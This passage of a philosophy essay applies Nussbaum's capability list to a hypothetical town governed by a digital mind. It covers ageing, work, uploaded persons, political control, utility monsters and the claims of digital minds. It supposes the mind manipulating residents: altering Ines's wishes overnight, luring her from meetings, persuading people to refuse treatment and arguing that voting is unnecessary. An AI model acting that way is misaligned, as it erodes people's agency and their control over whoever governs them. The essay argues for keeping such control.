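Nussbaum says that an immortal being would be engaged in a different search for the good, but she does not say that people should be forbidden to become immortal. If the government should let people choose to fast, it can presumably also let them choose to stop ageing.

But Nussbaum makes an exception for permanent losses, so she would probably object if a resident asked the mind to remove her own ability to grieve. She would have less reason to object to a request for perfect pitch. Bostrom's conditions for surviving a transformation similarly include gaining new capacities without sacrificing old ones.

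Whether a society ever has to provide enhancement depends largely on what other people have done. Suppose half the residents of a town take an implant that lets them read a 200-page proposal in ten minutes, and the council starts voting on proposals half an hour after publishing them. Ines, who has no implant, reads as well as she ever did but can no longer take part. She is like a wheelchair user in a town full of stairs. The council owes her a remedy, which could be an implant or simply a week's notice. If it offers only the implant, she has to have brain surgery to keep her vote. A society that permits enhancement therefore has to protect those who refuse it, and this will become more burdensome as enhancement becomes more popular.

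Ratti and Graves note that research on technology and capabilities is less developed than one might expect. Writing about medical software rather than posthumans, they think that people may add central capabilities to the list but may never remove one without violating human dignity. Nussbaum, however, says that the list is open to "supplementation (or deletion)". For each of the four items that the town's changes affect most, we can compare keeping the wording, replacing it with a more abstract purpose, and deleting the item to see which rule is safer.

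### A life of normal length when nobody ages

The first item on the list is being able to live a human life of normal length, without dying early or while life is still worth living. Current trends don't threaten this wording, since gains in life expectancy have slowed, according to Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low* (2026). But if ageing stopped and people died only in accidents, at a rate of one in a thousand each year, a tenth of them would die within about 105 years and half within 693, while a tenth would still be alive after 2,300. There would be an average lifespan, but no age would mark the end of a normal life, because at every age the most likely year of death would be the next one.

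If the town keeps the old wording and reads "normal" as about eighty years, the mind can withdraw treatment from everyone at eighty without breaking its promise. If "normal" means whatever is usual at the time, the standard rises as people live longer, which seems right, but it can also fall. If the mind persuaded most residents to decline treatment at sixty, sixty would become normal, and its promise would no longer protect residents over sixty who wanted to keep living.

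A more abstract version would entitle people to live for as long as their lives are worth living and the means exist to provide this for everybody, while leaving them free to stop. Bostrom similarly says that a person with a greatly extended healthspan could decide at any point not to use it. This version also handles scarcity better. If there is enough treatment to give everyone 150 years, the mind would not be allowed to give a few people 1,000 and the rest 80. The phrase "worth living" is a weakness, because the mind must not be the one to decide whether a life is worth living.

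People who do not age would need the guarantee of long life more than we do, because they would rely on treatment that the mind could withdraw. The guarantee therefore belongs on the list, even if they hardly seem to need it. They would also still share the human condition, since everyone in the example dies eventually, and facing death at an unknown date surely takes courage too.

### Seeking work on equal terms when there is none

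The tenth item includes the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others. In a town where machines do all the paid work, the mind satisfies this wording because every resident has the same zero chance of getting a job. It could also invent jobs, such as paying Ines to check sums that it has already checked.

The rest of the clause helps to show what the right was for. At work, people should be able to exercise practical reason and enter into relationships of mutual recognition with other workers. Checking the mind's sums offers neither. A job, like Vasanti's sewing, also provides a living that does not depend on a relative's goodwill. A more abstract version would therefore guarantee people a secure living, something to do that calls for judgement, and others who rely on them to do it.

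The mind could provide the first through a monthly payment, but if it could also stop the payments, the residents would be like the subjects of Pettit's oil-rich ruler. They would need something closer to ownership, such as irrevocable shares in the machines. The other two depend less on money. Residents can rely on each other to run a choir, bring up children or settle disputes. But if the mind would do all these things better, they must either prefer to do them for each other or reserve some for people.

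Deleting the right to seek employment might be reasonable if residents had all this. Marx would have called the right a response to defective conditions, and few people would miss wage labour for its own sake. But Nussbaum's warning about removing limits still applies. People who work for a living can go on strike, and they would lose that power along with the drudgery if society no longer needed their work.

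Capability theorists in official positions have not gone this far. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Index, which Sen helped to design. Its *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) argues that development depends less on what AI can do than on the choices people make about it. In the accompanying survey, according to SweDev, a Swedish network of development researchers, half of respondents thought that their jobs could be automated, but 60 per cent expected AI to affect their jobs positively and create new opportunities. About 20 per cent already used AI, according to UNDP. IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development* (2025) lists three recommendations, including an economy in which people collaborate with AI instead of competing with it. In such an economy, the old wording of the item stays meaningful as long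 as people still have something to do in the collaboration. The survey cannot show how long that will be, since it measures what people expected when most of them did not use AI.

### Bodily integrity for a person who is software

Suppose that Ines accepts the mind's offer, and a computer now runs her memories, habits and thoughts. Philosophers disagree about whether the result would be Ines or only something that remembers being her. An overnight transfer would also fail Bostrom's condition that the change be gradual. But assume that she has survived. (Whether digital minds that were never human have claims of their own is a separate matter.)

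The third item would protect her from violent assault, which is no longer possible, and let her move freely from place to place. An inspector applying the present wording might find nothing wrong, even though the computer's operator can read her thoughts, delete her memory of her aunt, copy her, or pause her for ten years. She would not notice the pause, so she would never complain about it.

The version of the list that Crocker prints includes having one's bodily boundaries "treated as sovereign", a phrase absent from the 2003 version. The phrase suggests a more abstract purpose, that nobody may enter, alter or confine a person without her consent. For Ines, this principle would forbid all four things the operator can do. Free movement would become the ability to leave for a different computer, which matters a great deal if she falls out with her host. The choice about having children would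 become, in part, a choice about being copied. That choice would need limits, because in a town of 1,000 people anyone who made 1,000 copies of herself could win every vote.

The abstract version also helps residents who still have bodies. It would count the mind's overnight removal of Ines's wish to attend meetings as a violation in itself, which the wording of practical reason did not quite do. It would not cover the concerts that lured her away from meetings, because playing music to someone does not involve entering their mind.

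Nussbaum might resist extending the item so far. Unlike Kant, who contrasted human dignity with our animal nature, she thinks it belongs to us as animals, and she lists the body second among her eight shared features. Someone who is never hungry or tired has moved a long way from the life she describes. But deleting the item because Ines has no body would leave her with less protection than a person who has one, even though other people now have far more power over her. If the species norm has this result, that is a reason to reject the norm.

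### Taking part in politics when digital minds govern

The tenth item also includes being able to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. This wording holds up best of the four because it was already fairly abstract. If the residents elect a council that chooses the flowers for the park while the mind sets the price of water, they are not participating in the choices that govern their lives, so the item covers their case as written.

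The number of decisions is more of a problem. Suppose the mind makes 10,000 a year. A resident who spent ten minutes on each would need nearly 1,700 hours, which is a full-time job. But she could vote on the rules that the mind must follow, and a panel of residents could check a random sample of its decisions. If the mind broke the rules in 2 per cent of cases, a sample of 200 would have about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one breach, and would take only 33 hours to read. The panel would have to be able to recognise a breach, and the town would have to be able to act on it.

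Defining political participation by a more abstract purpose is risky, because that purpose could be understood in two ways. One is that participation makes governments serve people's interests. A digital mind might serve those interests better than any electorate, and could then argue that it had made voting unnecessary. The other is that participation gives people control over whoever governs them, which the mind cannot do for them. Pettit and Begon would both insist on the second purpose. Anyone who accepts the first has no need to delete participation from the list, since it no longer requires anything of the residents.

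UNDP shares the concern about control. It says its report examines how AI can "enhance or subvert human agency" and recommends building human agency into AI systems at every stage from design to deployment. UNDP's slides about the survey contrast ordinary digital tools, which are passive and predictable, with AI agents, which can act autonomously and are often unpredictable and hard to interpret. The slides also compare people's *sense* of agency now with their sense of it in a future defined by AI. This comparison is useful, but a sense of agency is a feeling, and a mind that governed alone could give the residents a strong one, just as it could make them feel secure.

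### Telling revision from adaptation

A capability list that never changes will eventually protect things that no longer matter, but if it changes too easily, it will adapt to whatever a digital mind leads people to want. It will then have the same flaw as an adaptive preference. Nussbaum's early essay allows that new circumstances may only require specifying a virtue in a new way, or may change our view of what the virtue is. She does not offer a test for telling when either change is justified.

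One possible rule is that a society may reword or drop an item only if people can now get what the item was meant to secure in some other way. It is not enough that they have stopped wanting it. This rule is based on reasoning alone. Nobody has tried it out, and it does not come from Nussbaum or Sen.

| Proposed change | Can people get what the item was for in another way? | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
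| Stop guaranteeing smallpox vaccination once the disease is gone | Yes, nobody can catch it | Yes |
| Replace "normal length" with access to treatment for ageing | Yes, and more fully than before | Yes |
| Replace the right to seek work with payments that the mind may stop | No, the living is not secure | No |
| Close the meeting hall because nobody wants to meet | No, nothing else gives residents control | No |

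The rule gives sensible results in these cases, and applying it never requires finding out whether the mind caused the residents' indifference. It also fits one of Aristotle's examples of progress. Greeks used to carry swords everywhere, and presumably stopped when they had safer ways to protect themselves. But the rule doesn't fit his example of Greeks buying wives from one another, because abolishing that custom shouldn't have required finding another way to serve its purpose. So the rule needs an exception for entitlements that wrong somebody. Anyone using the exception must identify the victim, since otherwise the mind could use it to remove any entitlement people had grown tired of.

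Play is a harder case because it doesn't serve a further purpose. If people value it for its own sake, nothing else can take its place, so the town could never drop it, even if residents had outgrown play on their own over several centuries. Keeping it then would be a mistake, but not a very serious one, since the town would just go on paying for an empty playground. Wrongly closing the meeting hall would be worse, because residents would gradually lose the skills and interest they needed to get it back. It seems reasonable to accept many empty playgrounds to avoid one such closure.

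The rule also depends heavily on how people describe an item's purpose. If the hall exists so that the town is well governed, the mind can replace it, but if it exists so that residents can sit in that particular building, nobody can move it even across the street. When the town adopts the list, it could write down each item's purpose and require that purpose to include something people themselves can do or refuse. This would exclude "the town is well governed" but allow "residents can dismiss whoever governs them". The drafters would still get some purposes wrong, because they would have no experience of people who are software.

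A written purpose also helps only readers who understand it. Bostrom points out that young children cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, and suggests that we may be equally unable to understand posthuman emotions. Conversely, people whose minds had changed enough might read that the list protects the ability to grieve, find the idea baffling, and delete the item in good faith. They would need to ask someone who still knew what grief was. So the town has a reason besides fairness to protect residents who refuse enhancement, since they may be the only people left who can explain what some of the items were for.

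## Can listed entitlements be traded for larger benefits elsewhere?

Keeping the meeting hall in the ten-activity town open uses 10 units of resources a year. Suppose the digital mind that runs the town proposes to close the hall and use those units to run new conscious, extremely happy digital minds. The residents want the hall and would miss it, and nobody has tampered with their wishes, but the new minds would gain far more than the residents would lose. If a large enough gain to somebody else justifies closing the hall, the list protects the residents only until such minds can be created.

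### Utility monsters

The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised this problem in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. He imagined "utility monsters", who gain far more from anyone's sacrifice than that person loses. If a loaf of bread gives a person 1 unit of utility and always gives the monster 100, a utilitarian should give the monster every loaf. No human being is much like this, because someone who has just eaten dinner gains little from a second one.

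Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could be. They use the politer term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and describe nine ways in which digital minds might qualify. These include:

- *Cost.* If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would buy 120 months of life instead of one.
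- *Speed.* A mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of years in one calendar year.
- *Pleasure.* An animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal matters as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and the designers of a digital mind need not do the same.
- *Easy preferences.* A designer could create a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars.
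- *Copying.* Software is quick to copy, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans.

Some of these depend on a particular theory of well-being, and all of them assume that digital minds can have well-being. But Shulman and Bostrom need only one or two of the nine.

Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a town pays every resident an equal basic income, and digital minds have as good a claim to it as humans. If 1,000 residents share 10,000 units, each gets 10. If 99,000 digital minds join them, each gets 0.1, which might support a digital mind but not a human.

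Counting capabilities instead of happiness doesn't remove the problem either. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could also have more knowledge, achievement and friendship than any human. A society that tried to maximize total capability might close the hall just as readily as one that maximized happiness. To protect the residents, the society would also need a rule about who must get what.

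### Why one entitlement cannot pay for another

Nussbaum holds that each person is owed every central capability up to the threshold. She says a society that neglects one capability to promote the others has shortchanged its citizens, so excellent hospitals do not make up for the lack of a vote. Because she also treats each person as an end, benefits to other people cannot offset one person's lack of a vote either.

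Offers of payment cannot settle which freedoms to keep. Nussbaum contrasts the vote with the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet. Suppose 400 motorcyclists would each pay £50 to ride without a helmet, and 1,000 residents would each pay £5 to keep the vote. The motorcyclists' offers total £20,000 and the residents' total £5,000, so a society that went by these figures would give up the vote first. But if losing the vote is a cost "that in justice no citizen should be asked to bear", as Nussbaum holds, the size of the competing offer doesn't matter, even if a digital mind offers £20 billion.

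Sometimes every option denies somebody an entitlement. A poor family may be unable to eat unless their daughter works, and she cannot both work and go to school. Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguishes the obvious question of what to do from the tragic question of whether any option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis helps with the obvious question, but it can hide the tragic one by making the choice look like an ordinary comparison of costs.

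Nussbaum argues that facing the tragic question helps people design a society in which such choices arise less often, even though the family still has to choose. If the school served lunch, for example, the family's problem might disappear.

The proposal to close the hall is not a tragic conflict, as long as the new minds do not exist yet. Leaving them uncreated takes nothing from anyone who is owed it. Closing the hall would deny the residents something they are owed, so Nussbaum would strike that option off without asking how happy the new minds would be. (Some philosophers do think that failing to create very good lives would be a terrible loss. But even they would usually call it a loss of value and not a wrong done to somebody.)

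### Objections to thresholds

A threshold can look arbitrary. If decent housing means ten square metres a person, someone with 9.9 has an urgent claim of justice and someone with 10.1 has none, though their lives are almost the same. Nussbaum can reply that laws often draw such lines, as with the voting age, and that some items have a natural line because they require equality. She also rules out some thresholds as too low, such as free schooling only up to the age of twelve, which she thinks fails a nation's children. But if entitlements have absolute priority, a small change in a threshold can redirect a great deal of money, so it matters that the digital mind does not set the threshold.

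A more serious objection is that some people could never reach the threshold, however much a society spent on them. In a utilitarian critique of Nussbaum, Stein (2009) calls their claims "insatiable entitlements". For example, some people will die young whatever anyone does, but another doctor or research project might always give them a few more days. Stein reads Nussbaum as giving claims below the threshold absolute priority over all interests above it. On that reading, a country would have to spend everything it could spare on tiny improvements for these people before it paid for anything above the threshold.

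Nussbaum knows that some people cannot reach every threshold. She says society should give Sesha, a woman with severe cognitive disabilities, as many of the capabilities as it can. But she refuses to lower the threshold for disabled people, because that would be an easy way to avoid spending money on them. Stein replies that Nussbaum treats the cost as high but finite, when for some conditions it has no limit.

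He suggests that she could lower the threshold for a person when moving them towards it costs too much for the capability gained. This would be sensible in a society of humans. But if "too much" means that the money could do more good elsewhere, the utility monster problem returns, because any human's medicine would cost too much once the same money could give a digital mind a thousand happy years.

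A safer limit would weigh a person's claim to reach a threshold only against other people's claims to reach one. People would be entitled to whatever treatment their society could give to everyone in the same condition while still meeting other people's entitlements. This would stop one patient's treatment from closing all the schools, but the town could still spend its entire surplus on small improvements. To prevent that, it would also need a budget fixed in advance, which would compromise the absolute priority that Nussbaum wants.

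Nor does Nussbaum provide a rule for choosing between people who are all below the threshold. Stein gives a case in which doctors can help only one of three parties. If we take the normal lifespan to be 80 years, it looks like this:

| Whom the doctors help | Age at death without help | Age at death with help | Reason to choose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 40 | 60 | It adds the most years |
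| Person B | 30 | 35 | B is the worst off |
| Persons C and D | 78 each | 80 each | It brings the most people up to the threshold |

According to Stein, Nussbaum thinks that justice has already failed in such cases, so what to do next is a practical question, not one of justice. Stein objects that who gets a scarce organ is plainly a question of justice. He also argues that Nussbaum must in practice be giving weight to how much people benefit, because she supports special schools that help disabled children a lot but does not propose spending the same money on treatments that would hardly help anyone.

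Stein seems right that Nussbaum owes an answer and that the problem is permanent. Nussbaum accepts that no nation fully meets the demands of her list. But Stein's objection does not show that a society may trade entitlements for benefits of other kinds. For example, a hospital that cannot decide which of two patients should get a kidney can still be sure that it should not sell the kidney to pay for a concert.

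Nussbaum (2010), in *Reply to Diane Wood, Constitutions and Capabilities*, calls the list a minimum necessary condition of social justice, so it leaves open most questions of distribution above the threshold. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies that show how much room this leaves: giving humans all the world's resources, giving super-beneficiaries all of them, or giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. Someone who wants to maximize total well-being would consider the third policy about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary humans might find it more than 90 per cent as desirable as the first, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

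If 0.01 per cent were enough to bring every human above every threshold, the third policy could satisfy most of the list. It might still fail on political participation, since the owners of the other 99.99 per cent would have a lot of influence over humans. Shulman and Bostrom say that the harder problem is keeping such a division in place once one side is able to trample the other.

### A formula that limits trade-offs

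Most formulas that add up benefits allow a large enough gain to outweigh any loss. Heitzig and Potham designed theirs so that this is not always possible. Their measure of a person's power, *I*, depends on how many possible goals she could attain and how reliably. To combine everyone's power into a total, they use

*P = −log₂ ( the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people ),*

where *ξ* is a number above zero that sets how strongly the formula counts against inequality. If *ξ* is 2, a person who is certain of being able to attain any of *n* goals adds 1/*n*² to the sum. Someone with one option adds 1, someone with two adds a quarter, and someone with a million adds almost nothing. A smaller sum means a higher total.

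If four people can each either go out or stay in, each adds a quarter to the sum, for a total of 1. If somebody then locks one of them in, she alone adds 1, so the sum stays above 1 however many options the other three get. No gain to them can make up for the loss of her last bit of choice.

The protection is narrower than it sounds, as a few more cases show:

| Change from two options each | Sum before | Sum after | Does the total rise? |
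|---|---|---|---|
| One person is locked in, three others get five options each | 1 | 1.12 | No |
| One person is locked in, four others get five options each | 1.25 | 1.16 | Yes |
| One person has only a 30% chance of getting out, three others get five options each | 1 | 0.96 | Yes |

When *ξ* is 2, a fourth beneficiary is enough to justify locking someone in. Even with three beneficiaries, a system that maximized this total could take away most of her chance of going out, as long as it left her some.

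Raising *ξ* protects people against larger groups. The formula blocks the trade when at most 2^*ξ* − 1 others gain, so a setting of 10 would protect each resident of a town of 1,000 against the other 999. Protecting one person against the rest of humanity would take a setting of about 33.

But a high setting brings back Stein's objection. If *ξ* is 10 and one resident has only one option, giving her an 8 per cent chance of a second would count for more than any gain, however large, to 60 people who have two options each. Heitzig and Potham admit that such strong aversion to inequality may look extreme, but suggest that the idea of minimal individual rights could justify it.

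The formula also limits how much a utility monster's gains could count. Someone with two options adds a quarter to the sum, so giving them even infinite power could reduce the sum by no more than that quarter. The sum covers only humans, so no gain to digital minds could outweigh a human's loss. This protects the residents completely against that kind of trade, but only by leaving out the minds' interests. It also requires somebody to decide whether a person who has moved onto a computer still counts as human, and Heitzig and Potham expect such questions to arise.

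If we let digital minds into the sum, no fixed setting would be enough. With *ξ* at 10, it would take 1,024 beneficiaries to outweigh a human's last bit of choice, and a digital mind might be able to make that many copies of itself in an afternoon. (Each copy would add a term to the sum and so lower the total, which gives a system with this objective a reason not to create them. It would have the same reason to discourage human births.)

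### What digital minds might be owed

Leaving digital minds out because they are not human would be hard to reconcile with Nussbaum's treatment of animals. In her Tanner Lectures, Nussbaum (2003) criticised Rawls for basing personhood on rationality, which makes it difficult to explain well what we owe to animals or to people with mental disabilities. Stein reports that Nussbaum later drew up a list of capabilities for animals in *Frontiers of Justice*, much of it similar to the human list. She thought it wise to begin by banning cruelty and to move gradually towards a consensus against killing the more complex animals for food.

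Extending this to digital minds requires more than removing the word "human". A dog's entitlements depend on what dogs are like, just as a species norm helps to determine ours. A digital mind may have no species, and its designer may have decided what it needs. One designer could make a mind that needs fourteen stars to live a good life, and another could make one that needs a continent of computers to flourish. If each is owed whatever its own kind of life requires, the second designer has created a utility monster that makes its claims through the list. The threshold for a digital mind therefore cannot simply be whatever its designer says it needs.

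*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an online commentary, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the threat from a single being who benefits more than any human with the threat from a crowd who outweigh humans by their number. A threshold deals well with the single being, whose claim has no special priority once it has enough, but not with the crowd, because each member has a separate claim and even modest claims add up.

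Suppose the town has a million units a year, and that it takes 100 units to keep a resident above every threshold and 1 unit to do the same for a digital mind. The 1,000 residents need 100,000 units, so everyone can have what they are owed as long as there are no more than 900,000 digital minds. But if there is one digital mind to begin with and the number doubles every month, there will be over a million after twenty months.

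Someone will then be below the threshold whatever the town does, and Nussbaum has no rule for choosing who. The rule that favoured C and D over A would be disastrous for the residents, because giving up on one resident would pay for 100 minds.

The town could have foreseen this tragic conflict, so it should ask the tragic question before anybody makes the copies. Shulman and Bostrom compare the case to one in which humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by making parents post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. A similar rule could forbid anyone, human or digital, from creating a mind without first setting aside the means to keep it above its thresholds. The rule would limit a digital mind's freedom to reproduce, but it would treat all creators alike.

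More resources would not settle the conflict over votes. If 900,000 digital minds can each vote, they outnumber the residents by 900 to 1, and the residents' right to participate effectively in politics may give them little influence. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share her own vote with them, which would stop people from winning elections by copying themselves. That rule would not help if most of the minds were separate individuals from the start. One possibility is to let each group veto the removal of its own entitlements, and nothing else. The residents could then keep the hall without controlling the minds, and the minds could protect their own entitlements in the same way.

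Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating digital minds that reliably support special protections for humans, which they compare to the support societies already give to expensive minorities such as elderly people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They also ask whether it is objectionable to engineer a mind's preferences so that it consents. Anyone who relies on a capability list should be especially uneasy about such engineering. If Ines's indifference to meetings does not cancel what the town owes her, because someone else may have produced that indifference, then a digital mind's engineered contentment with less than its due cannot cancel what the town owes the mind. Its makers could still design it to respect the residents' entitlements, as parents teach their children to respect other people's, but they would also have to meet the mind's own entitlements.
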